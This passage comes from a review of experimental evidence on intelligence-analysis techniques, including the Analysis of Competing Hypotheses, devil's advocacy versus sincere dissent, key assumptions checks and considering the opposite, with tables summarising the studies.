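| Checked whether the conclusion would survive a change of assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
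| Used the tribes' base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes equally | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The last two rows include only those control analysts whose written work allowed the comparison.

Most of the ACH group also ignored the technique's central rule. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as their training required. Nineteen added up evidence both for and against each tribe, and one counted only the evidence in favour. Using both kinds of evidence was arguably an improvement on the rule, which discards a lot of information. But the trial therefore mostly tested what analysts do after a course in ACH, and is much weaker evidence about ACH carried out exactly as taught.

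### Larger experiments, from 2019 to 2021

Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on a realistic intelligence scenario and later published a book on the research. She looked for confirmation bias and for serial-position effects, in which the weight given to evidence depends on when it arrives. ACH reduced neither (*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* summarises the result). The failure to reduce serial-position effects matters because an ACH matrix keeps all the evidence in view, which should lead analysts to give the first and last reports equal attention.

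Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' theorem into smaller steps. Participants playing the part of analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using a technique. Neither method improved accuracy, and ACH made the probabilities less coherent. The Bayesian method's failure suggests that ACH's faulty arithmetic is not the only obstacle to accuracy, and that people may struggle to supply good inputs to any such procedure.

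The experiment also tested double-counting by including two perfectly correlated cues in the evidence. ACH users tended to rate both as if they were independent, and this tendency was stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Karvetski and Mandel later suggested that people filling in a matrix copy a pattern they have just seen, so they give an obvious repetition the same ratings again.

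A common complaint about these experiments is that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, vaguer cases in which they had to decide whether a gang member or a street artist had made some graffiti. The participants read background checks that used terms such as "likely" and claims from informants whose reliability was coded from A to F. Each participant had already assigned a probability to every phrase and code, so the researchers could use Bayes' theorem to calculate what followed from that person's own reading of the evidence.

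The cases had no known right answers, so the researchers measured coherence instead of accuracy. They checked, for example, whether the probabilities people gave the two hypotheses summed to 1, and whether people gave matching answers to pairs of cases that differed only in surface details. ACH gave no advantage on these tests. With or without it, people gave probabilities that summed to more than 1, answered paired cases differently and changed their minds too little in response to evidence.

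Another check covered only the ACH users, because the control group didn't rate how consistent the evidence was with each hypothesis. A report that there is a 50% chance that the suspect is a gang member favours neither of two hypotheses, but they tended to rate it as more consistent with the one it mentioned. This is a fault in the ratings ACH depends on, but without control ratings for comparison, it doesn't show that ACH made anyone's judgement worse.

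Maegherman and colleagues (2021) gave 191 law students a criminal case in which the suspect looked guilty, then let them choose questions that might confirm or undermine that impression. One group learned ACH, and the other received only information about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate him, and both lowered their estimates of his guilt after seeing the answers. ACH made no difference to those estimates. The students showed little confirmation bias for ACH to remove, perhaps because both groups had just heard about bias. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

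### The layout of the matrix

Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested one feature of ACH in isolation, the table's layout. They gave 161 staff and students at a UK university evidence already rated against two hypotheses. One group saw the usual ACH table, with a column for each hypothesis. A second saw the same table with a row for each hypothesis, and a third read the ratings as paragraphs of text.

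In the main problem, hypothesis A had more support than B but also much more evidence against it. If a strong rating counts double, A had 9 points for and 10 against, while B had 6 for and 4 against. Anyone who looked only at the supporting evidence would therefore choose A, but looking at the opposing evidence, or at both kinds, would lead them to B.

With the ACH layout, 62% of participants chose A, compared with 67% with the text and only 39% when each hypothesis had its own row. The researchers suggest that people read more easily across than down, and that a row for each hypothesis lets them deal with one hypothesis at a time. This would fit the results from the UK analysts. People reading across an ACH matrix compare the hypotheses on a single item, which should help them judge how useful that item is. To reach a conclusion, they need everything known about one hypothesis, which they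 can read across a single row in a table with a row for each hypothesis.

It is too early to redesign the matrix on this evidence, because the comparison used only one problem with two hypotheses. The researchers also say that it did not test ACH as a whole, since nobody taught the participants to count inconsistencies.

Dhami and colleagues also gave problems of this kind, in the ACH layout, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without teaching them ACH. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone. Another 15% relied on opposing evidence alone, as ACH recommends, and 66% weighed both. Most also changed their choice when they learned that the evidence behind it had low credibility. The nine people who relied only on opposing evidence were the least responsive to credibility. Three of them changed their choice, but nine people are too few for a firm conclusion.

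The researchers take this as evidence against the common view that analysts are prone to confirmation bias, but it is evidence against only one version of that view. The problems were about two unnamed hypotheses, so the participants, unlike the analysts in the Iraq case, had no existing belief to protect.

Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) built and tested a more flexible technique in a web application. It borrows parts of ACH but has no matrix, and it uses supporting evidence when ranking the hypotheses. The matrix and the exclusion of supporting evidence from the ranking are the two features that most distinguish ACH from other ways of comparing explanations, so results with this technique cannot settle whether ACH works.

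The main controlled comparisons are as follows.

| Study | Participants | ACH compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folker (2000) | Military intelligence analysts | Less formal methods | More accurate in one of two experiments |
| Lehner and colleagues (2008) | 24 analysts and non-analysts | No ACH training | Less confirmation bias, but only in non-analysts |
| Mandel and colleagues (2018) and Dhami and colleagues (2019) | 50 UK analysts | Short written instructions | Better ratings of evidence, no gain in accuracy or coherence, less use of base rates |
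| Whitesmith (2019) | People judging an intelligence scenario | No ACH | No reduction in confirmation bias or order effects |
| Karvetski and colleagues (2020) | People acting as analysts | A Bayesian method and a control group | No gain in accuracy, lower coherence |
| Karvetski and Mandel (2020) | 227 Canadian graduates | No technique | No gain in coherence |
| Maegherman and colleagues (2021) | 191 law students | Information about bias | No difference in the choice of evidence or in judgements of guilt |

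### Why the reviews disagree

In a 2017 review of twelve structured techniques, Stephen Coulthart wrote that ACH was "found to be effective and had a highly credible evidence base". But Wilcox and Mandel, in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), concluded that ACH does little or nothing overall to improve the quality of judgement and may harm it, although parts of it might help. They advise agencies not to make the technique or training in it compulsory.

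Timing accounts for much of the disagreement. Wilcox and Mandel found seven articles describing six experiments, of which only Lehner's had appeared when Coulthart wrote. Their count matches the table if Folker's study is left out and the two papers on the UK analysts are counted as one experiment.

The two reviews also seem to have counted different things as evidence. Coulthart's review grew out of a dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which sampled a large body of research for studies relevant to each technique. A main finding was that weighting evidence appears to matter more than looking for evidence that disproves a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result. This supports one component of ACH but counts against another, since Heuer made disproof central to the method. Wilcox and Mandel instead asked whether people who use the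 whole procedure make better judgements. A procedure can contain a useful step and still not improve people's judgements, as the UK analysts' ratings of the evidence show.

Wilcox and Mandel's verdict is better supported, because it rests on direct tests of the technique. It isn't entirely independent of those tests, because Mandel co-wrote four of the seven articles and had criticised ACH in print for years. But the other three experiments came from separate teams and found no general benefit either, so bias on Mandel's part is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The one encouraging result, Lehner's, did not extend to analysts.

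### Whether the trials were fair to ACH

Supporters of ACH can object that the experiments look nothing like intelligence work. Mandel and colleagues accept that their task was artificial but see no reason why ACH should help with ambiguous problems when it failed on a well-defined one. This reasoning doesn't account for the amount of evidence. The CIA's manual recommends ACH for "a large amount of data", far more than twelve facts on a sheet of paper. A matrix might be unnecessary for a small problem but valuable for one with two hundred reports. In most of these experiments the researchers also supplied the hypotheses, so those experiments couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed.

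The later experiments answer part of the objection. ACH gave no advantage when Karvetski and Mandel used vague wording and informants of uncertain reliability, or when the students in Maegherman's experiment chose which evidence to collect.

Another possibility is that ACH works mainly in teams, though nobody has demonstrated a benefit for them. Heuer thought the matrix would show colleagues exactly where they disagreed and make the argument less personal. The controlled trials provide almost no evidence on this, because they tested people working alone. Convertino's student teams still showed confirmation bias while using ACH, but the study had no comparison teams working without it.

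The complaint about brief training is weaker. The analysts' own organisation designed and taught the half-day course, so the trial, though short on instruction, was a fair test of the training the organisation provided. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the counting rule, but more instruction may not solve that problem. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which US Army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one US agency, a third said they never used structured techniques. Analysts who thought the techniques valuable were more likely to use them, whereas time pressure made no measurable difference.

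Following ACH more closely would not necessarily have produced better answers. In the previous section's worked example, an analyst who followed the rule faithfully ended with a four-way tie, and 20 of the 25 trained analysts did rank at least two tribes equally. The human trials show what happens when people learn ACH and then follow some of it. A researcher can make a language model fill in every cell and can calculate the totals separately, so a test on models could come closer to measuring the procedure itself.

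Low statistical power is a good reason to disregard most of the early studies of ACH, but not the later ones with unfavourable results. A study with 25 analysts in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a training course. The UK groups differed in accuracy by about half that much, and the control group was more accurate. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that small would require about 85 analysts in each group.

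The difference in average error was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of .02 with ACH to a deterioration of .11. An improvement of .02 would have removed only about a tenth of the control group's error, so the data are evidence against a large benefit on this task. That evidence is weaker once the probabilities are adjusted to sum to 1, because the interval then includes an improvement of about .04, compared with an average error of .15. The experiments with 227 and 191 people were large enough to detect differences of about 0.4 standard deviations, but neither measured accuracy against a known answer.

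### Evidence of harm

Some of the researchers' stronger statements go beyond their data. Mandel and colleagues write that analysts left to their own devices "performed better than analysts who used ACH". They did so on average in this sample, but if ACH had no effect, a gap in accuracy at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The trial therefore did not show that ACH makes analysts less accurate. Neither did the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, in which individual accuracy was about the same with and without ACH.

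The evidence of harm is stronger for specific parts of the reasoning. In the UK trial, three ACH analysts used the base rates, compared with 13 in the control group, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. This may be because people who concentrate on filling in the matrix forget about anything outside it. Karvetski and colleagues found that ACH lowered coherence, and the UK trial found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. A plausible cause is that ACH users rate every hypothesis separately, and no step requires them to check that the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

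An agency could probably fix both faults by adding a row for base rates and a final check on the total, but nobody has shown that the repaired version would beat a few well-chosen questions. Until someone does, Wilcox and Mandel's advice against compulsory use is reasonable even if ACH doesn't make analysts less accurate, because training and filling in the matrix take time that analysts could spend on something else.

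## Devil's advocacy in human groups

Devil's advocacy requires no matrix and little training, and it has a better experimental record than ACH. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began appointing someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. In the CIA manual's version, the advocate builds the strongest available case for an alternative to a single, firmly held view. Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether the advocate believes that case.

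### The procedure and its relatives

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan tested a typical version of devil's advocacy in 1986. Half of a small group drafts a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it. The other half writes a critique that attacks both but proposes nothing in their place. The drafters then revise their work, and the exchange continues until both halves can accept the result.

In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason introduced to business planning in 1969, the critics also propose a rival plan, built on plausible opposites of the original plan's main assumptions. The group then debates both plans. This avoids a weakness of devil's advocacy, which can convince a group that its plan is bad without suggesting a better one. But it may narrow the discussion to two plans when a third would be best.

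In Team A/Team B analysis, two teams argue for competing views. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes the 1976 experiment that gave the method its name. George H. W. Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, let "B Teams" compete with government analysts on three questions about Soviet strategic forces. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked constructively. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, took up the much broader topic of Soviet objectives and wrote a long polemic against the government's analysts, which someone promptly leaked. Heuer thought structured debates were useful but regretted the name, which reminded him of "predictable failure and entrenched warfare".

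### Two ways a challenger could help

The obvious benefit of a devil's advocate is that they supply counterarguments. People who favour a plan may never have looked for its faults, and a critic who finds a real one gives them a reason to change it. This benefit doesn't depend on who the critic is, so a written critique should work as well as a live one.

The other possible benefit is that a devil's advocate could encourage members of a group to voice doubts they keep to themselves because everyone else seems to agree. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people who heard a unanimous group misjudge the length of a line went along with it about a third of the time. They conformed far less often when one other person disagreed with the group. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth concludes in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*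 that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even a mistaken challenger frees others to speak. Her working paper *Minority influence theory* (2010) adds that dissent leads the majority itself to consider more options.

A devil's advocate may help a group by supplying arguments or by making dissent safe. Supplying arguments should help even when everyone in the group sincerely agrees, while making dissent safe should help only when some members have private doubts. Most experiments were not designed to separate these explanations.

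### Better plans than without a challenge

The favourable evidence comes mainly from research on business strategy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. The comparison group usually received an expert's advice without any criticism of it.

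In many of the early experiments, people learned to predict an outcome from several imperfect clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) doubted that such set-ups represented the techniques properly, partly because their own results suggested that the order of presentation could matter. A person who reads a critique alone also has no colleagues to persuade or fear. These experiments therefore support the value of counterarguments but provide almost no evidence on whether an advocate makes dissent safer.

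In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups of business students analysed a company's situation using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of the devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry groups more highly than those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to continue working together.

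*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with its own members' work. Groups that used either technique produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not. This suggests that structured conflict helps a group use what its members know. But the comparison is a weak test, because a group could outperform its average member simply by adopting its best member's ideas.

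Two other experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* studied groups that met face to face or by computer. Those using devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, contrary to the 1986 result, though the groups took longer to produce a plan. A comparison with 12 or 13 groups on each side can reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so conflicting results are not surprising.

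Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, whereas case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, while the field studies mostly involved practising managers, whose leaders took part. Field studies are more realistic, but without a control group they can't isolate the technique's effect.

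A company case of this kind also has no outcome to check. Judges rate the written plan instead, and a group that has just answered a critique will probably write a more thorough one. Thoroughness is useful, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. ACH made the UK analysts more thorough without improving their answers.

### Assigned advocates and sincere dissenters

Nemeth asked whether an advocate playing a part has the same effect as someone who really disagrees. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments, both published in 2001.

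The first used a personal injury case. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from $1–75,000 to more than $525,000. People in a pretest had favoured low awards, and every participant started below $150,000.

The messages that participants appeared to receive from one another were preprogrammed. Each participant read that two others agreed with her. The remaining member either agreed too, sincerely argued for high compensation, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

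Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted them and noted which were the participant's own and which side each supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. People who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position than the sincere dissenter's group did.

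The second experiment, in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the solutions people proposed. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds by computer, and one member was an accomplice typing from a script. In one condition the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was assigned to play devil's advocate, and her real opinion was either unknown, opposed to the script or the same as it.

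Participants who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the advocates. This was true even when the advocate was known to believe her own arguments. She said and believed the same things as the sincere dissenter, and differed only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the role. The three kinds of advocate did not differ significantly from one another, though that is weak evidence that they are equally effective.

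Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a role-player because they can't change that person's mind. Business Standard's *Book Extract* offers another explanation, that assigned advocates have little to gain from pressing their case and often give up too easily. This may well happen in real meetings, but it can't explain Nemeth's results, because the advocates and dissenters followed the same script.

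Nemeth concludes that devil's advocacy appears to have the opposite of its intended effect. The results she describes support a weaker claim, because they compare an advocate with a sincere dissenter. People who meet no opposition may defend their view just as much, in which case the advocate would be useless but harmless. Defending a view is also not always an error, since finding good answers to a critique should make people more confident in a view that is right. Neither experiment scored decisions against a correct answer.

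The first experiment was also unlikely to show the social benefit. Every participant favoured low compensation, so an advocate had no hidden supporters of a high award to encourage.

### Information search and losing investments

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied an earlier stage of the process, the search for information. They asked 201 employees and managers which alternative they each preferred, then formed three-person groups in which either all the members agreed or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The study measured confirmation bias directly, by how far each group sought information that supported its preferred alternative.

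Real disagreement reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, presumably because discovering that a colleague disagrees makes people less sure of themselves and more willing to read opposing material. The experiment complements Nemeth's because its dissenters argued in their own words and its participants came from working organisations. But the 201 participants formed only 67 groups. If half of them had a devil's advocate, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest benefit.

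This design also doesn't isolate the effect of sincerity. Someone who really prefers another option usually has reasons for it and may keep defending it to the end, while an assigned advocate may have neither the reasons nor the persistence. The greater effect of real disagreement might therefore come partly from better arguments, which Nemeth's scripts held constant.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used similar groups to study the tendency to keep putting money into a losing option. Over several decisions, this tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. This is the expected result if the advocate mainly helps an existing minority speak. However, this is only one experiment, and the researchers discuss whether investing less was the rational choice.

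The main group experiments measured quite different things.

| Study | Participants | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) | Business students | Rated quality of plans and assumptions | Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry beat consensus |
| Nemeth's compensation experiment (2001) | People reading preprogrammed messages | Number and direction of thoughts | More balanced with a sincere dissenter than with an advocate |
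| Nemeth and colleagues (2001) | Groups of four, including an accomplice | Number and quality of solutions | More and better with a sincere dissenter than with any advocate |
| Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) | 201 employees and managers | Bias in the information sought | Real disagreement reduced it more than an advocate |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues (2009) | Groups of three | Money put into a losing option | Less in divided groups with an advocate |

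### Experience in the intelligence agencies

None of these experiments tested working intelligence analysts. The participants closest to them in background were probably managers who plan for a living, such as the fast-advancing middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989). The evidence from intelligence work consists of little more than the opinions of officials, which Marchio's history collects.

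After US agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, concluded that the consensus needed "an automatic challenge". His staff completed a study of how to provide one in November 1974. Most of the managers they interviewed opposed a permanent devil's advocate. Some thought role-playing drives the advocate to increasingly extreme positions, since everyone knows the dissent is artificial. One senior officer asked what policymakers should do with an opposing case that nobody had grounds to believe.

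George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, objected that majorities are sometimes wrong but not always. Suppose a group's consensus is right on 80 questions out of 100. If an advocate persuades the group to reverse half of its 20 errors and 10% of its 80 correct judgements, it gains ten right answers and loses eight. If the group instead reverses 15% of its correct judgements, it loses twelve and ends up worse off. An advocate helps only if the case is noticeably more persuasive when the consensus is wrong, and skill at arguing for any position makes that less likely.

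In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson recommended a compromise in which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. A 1977 CIA study called one use of the technique in a national estimate "very useful", but in 1982 a panel of senior reviewers described a mixed record and suggested trying it on one or two subjects first. After the attacks of September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate position. The 1977 and 1982 judgements come from people who knew the work well, but nobody compared estimates written with and without an advocate.

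### The disagreement over the verdict

A 2023 review in the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence* found empirical support for devil's advocacy and brainstorming but none for ACH. Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, had already reported moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. Artner and colleagues, however, cited academic studies in which the technique did not necessarily lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already favoured.

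Much of this disagreement comes from what the advocate was compared with. The 2023 review relies largely on experiments by Schwenk and Richard Cosier, which tested an advocate against unchallenged advice or consensus. It does not cite Nemeth's experiments, which compared an advocate with a sincere dissenter. The most reasonable reading of the evidence is that an assigned advocate is better than no challenge but worse than real disagreement.

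If someone on an agency's team already disagrees, that person is more useful than a colleague appointed to play devil's advocate. If everyone agrees, Nemeth's results don't help the manager much, because she cannot order somebody to hold a different opinion, but she can bring in people who already do. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002) reviews multiple advocacy, in which a president hears from several advisers who favour different policies. It reports that such practices have helped to uncover avoidable errors, although governments applied them unevenly. It rates devil's advocacy as "of some help" against conformity but hard to put into practice.

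The case for devil's advocacy is still stronger than the case for ACH, because several experiments found that it led to better plans. But this advantage is partly due to easier tests, since most of those experiments didn't check results against a calculated solution, as the UK trial of ACH did. Nobody has yet shown that an advocate improves the accuracy of intelligence forecasts.

### When a challenge is likely to work

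Sincerity has the most direct support, since Nemeth's scripts varied almost nothing else. But sincerity alone is not enough. Pipes's team sincerely disagreed with the government's analysts, and the result was a political fight. Real conflict may also do harm that a short experiment does not capture. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse and be less satisfied, although poor performance may also cause arguments.

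A challenger also seems to help more when group members know different things. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate from their own share. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at first chose that candidate significantly more often, even when none of them had initially preferred that candidate, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively.

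This is better evidence for dissent than counts of thoughts or ratings of plans, because the task had a correct answer. It also shows how a mistaken dissenter can be useful, by prompting colleagues to share facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. An advocate who has read the same file as everyone else has fewer new facts to contribute. Richard Shryock, who led the review of the 1973 failure, similarly argued that a challenger's value lay in a different perspective. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions or read every scrap of current reporting.

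Finally, somebody has to answer the challenge. In Schweiger's procedure the drafters must revise until their critics are satisfied, which may be why the technique did well there. General Daniel Graham made a much weaker proposal in 1974, to put the dissent in an annex to the estimate, "clearly labeled as an artificial position", where analysts could have left it unanswered. No experiment has isolated the effect of requiring an answer by giving groups the same critique and making only some of them reply. Such a test would be simple to run, with people or with one AI model criticising another.

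## Key assumptions checks, premortems and considering the opposite

Devil's advocacy normally needs a second person, but an analyst can use the techniques in this section alone. In a key assumptions check, the analyst mainly lists the assumptions behind a judgement, whereas in a premortem, or when told to consider the opposite, the analyst tries to explain how things could turn out differently. Psychologists have tested this kind of explanation in many experiments, but hardly anyone has tested listing assumptions.

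### The steps of a key assumptions check

The procedure in the CIA's manual has four steps:

1. Write out the current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the judgement to be valid.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions.
4. Cut the list down to the assumptions the judgement really needs, and consider what information would undermine them.

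The check is most useful at the start of a project, according to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the procedure. Analysts can repeat it before finalising a judgement, or when a team has worked on a subject long enough to form a fixed view. The CIA's advice column also recommends it for judgements that rest on old or dwindling information.

The manual's example is the 2002 hunt for the Washington sniper. Many people were looking for a lone gunman in a white van, but the killers were two men in a blue car.

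### The Iraq judgement as an example

The 2002 estimate on Iraq shows what the steps involve. At the top, the analyst would write the judgement that Iraq has active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. A presidential commission reported on the intelligence failure in 2005. Its chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, describes the analysts' reasoning in enough detail to reconstruct four of their assumptions.

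| Assumption | Why analysts held it | A possible challenge in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has resumed its earlier nuclear work | After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered a far larger programme than they had estimated | A joint assessment in 1997 found "no firm evidence that reconstitution had begun" |
| The aluminium tubes Iraq is buying are for enriching uranium | The tubes could be used in centrifuges, and Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work | They have the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq declared in 1996 |
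| Iraq's denials are part of a deception | Iraq had deceived inspectors before | A country without a programme would also deny having one |
| The reports of mobile biological weapons facilities are reliable | They matched what analysts already believed | Virtually all of them come from one source, code-named Curveball |

The assumption about denials was especially damaging because it led analysts to discount evidence against their other assumptions. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. They ended up treating both confirming and contradictory facts as support for their theory. But Iraq would have denied having a programme whether or not it had one, so its denial had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

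Knowing which assumptions failed makes this list easy to draw up, and the commission itself called hindsight an occupational hazard. But each challenge in the table uses only information available before the war.

Even so, the list might not have changed the estimate. Analysts knew about the rocket explanation and rejected it. They seem to have lacked a convincing account of why a country without weapons would behave as Iraq did. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* gives one. After inspectors caught Iraq hiding weapons, Saddam Hussein had the rest destroyed secretly and without records, so Iraq could not prove they were gone. Challenging the assumptions might have led somebody to think of this account, but none of the four steps requires analysts to come up with one.

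### RAND's review of 63 intelligence papers

No published controlled trial appears to have tested the key assumptions check by itself. None of the experiments in Artner and colleagues' 2016 survey of the evidence did so. The closest may be Murukannaiah's small experiment with extra prompts for ACH users, which did not establish whether stating more assumptions made the users more accurate.

Artner and colleagues also carried out a pilot review of finished intelligence papers, looking for any sign of a structured technique.

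| Sample | Papers | Papers using any technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 |

Ten of the 18 papers used alternative scenarios. The reviewers described only one paper built around a key assumptions check, and none that used ACH. Analysts may have used techniques without mentioning them, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA assessments, because almost all included a note on how the analysts had designed the research.

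The paper that used a key assumptions check identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each one, it weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps in the information and considered what would follow if the assumption were wrong. It also looked for signs that the assumption had once been true but no longer was. The reviewers thought this worked well for specialists, but probably not for a senior reader who wanted a single forecast.

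Overall, the papers that used techniques covered a wider range of outcomes than those that didn't. They also separated assumptions from judgements and set out arguments somewhat better. Papers without techniques tended to predict that current trends would continue, without stating or questioning the assumptions behind this. But the reviewers judged that both groups generally met the official tradecraft standards, though results on individual standards were mixed.

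These differences can't show that the techniques improved the papers. Analysts and their managers decided when to use a technique, and those who did may already have had more time or more interest in alternatives. The papers that used a technique were also all mainly about how events might develop, which invites several answers, while some of the others dealt with factual questions. The comparison is partly circular too, because a paper built on alternative scenarios covers several outcomes by definition. The reviewers did not examine accuracy, and they warned against applying their conclusions to intelligence papers in general.

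The review notes that many of the National Intelligence Council's papers opened with their key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. The analysts had completed the most visible part of the check, but readers still saw only one explanation.

### Considering the opposite

In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely, an effect called the explanation bias. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) reports that other researchers have found this bias in predictions about elections and sports, and that in one experiment its effects were still present a week later. Analysts who have spent months writing up one hypothesis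 may come to think it more likely for the same reason.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested a remedy for bias in two experiments with 150 participants in all. One examined how people with firm views on capital punishment judge new research on it, and the other examined which questions people choose when they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to consider the opposite, for example by asking themselves whether they would have rated a study's methods the same way if its results had favoured the other side.

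In both experiments, telling people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. It is unlikely that participants were just trying to please the researchers, because the instruction to be fair made it even more obvious what the researchers wanted. People who try to be fair may believe they already are, whereas the instruction to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do.

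Hirt and Markman tested whether the alternative people consider has to be the opposite. In their first experiment, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter and judged how a taste for risk relates to success in the job. The information was balanced to show no relationship. Some students then explained why one possibility (a positive relationship, a negative one or none) might be true. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did mathematics problems instead. All the students then estimated the real correlation on a scale from −1 to 1.

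| What the students explained | Average estimate of the correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | .32 |
| A negative relationship | −.17 |
| No relationship | .29 |
| A positive relationship | .65 |
| Two different relationships (six groups) | .26 to .33 |

Explaining one positive or negative relationship moved the students' estimates a long way, and explaining a second relationship brought them back. It made no difference whether the second was the opposite of the first. Students who had explained two relationships were as confident in their estimates as everyone else, so they had not simply become confused. When they gave reasons for their estimates, they were as likely to mention a relationship they had not explained as one they had.

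In another experiment, 548 students read about an upcoming game between two football teams. Some explained both why one team might win narrowly and why the same team might win convincingly. Compared with the control group, a larger share of the facts they remembered favoured that team, but their predictions were much less one-sided than those of students who had explained only a convincing win. Hirt and Markman conclude that a second explanation leads people to imagine further outcomes for themselves. Their third experiment found that the alternative has to seem plausible for this to work.

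Students in the firefighter experiment who had a second task read beforehand that the first relationship was "obviously" not the only possible one. Students who gave only one explanation did not see this hint, so the hint could account for part of the difference between the groups. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because a hint alone should work just as well when the alternative is implausible.

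A more important limit is that students who explained two relationships came no closer to the zero correlation in the material than students who explained nothing, although they may have been drawing sensibly on what they already knew about firefighting. The experiment therefore shows that explaining an alternative can undo the effect of a one-sided explanation, but not that it makes judgements more accurate than explaining nothing.

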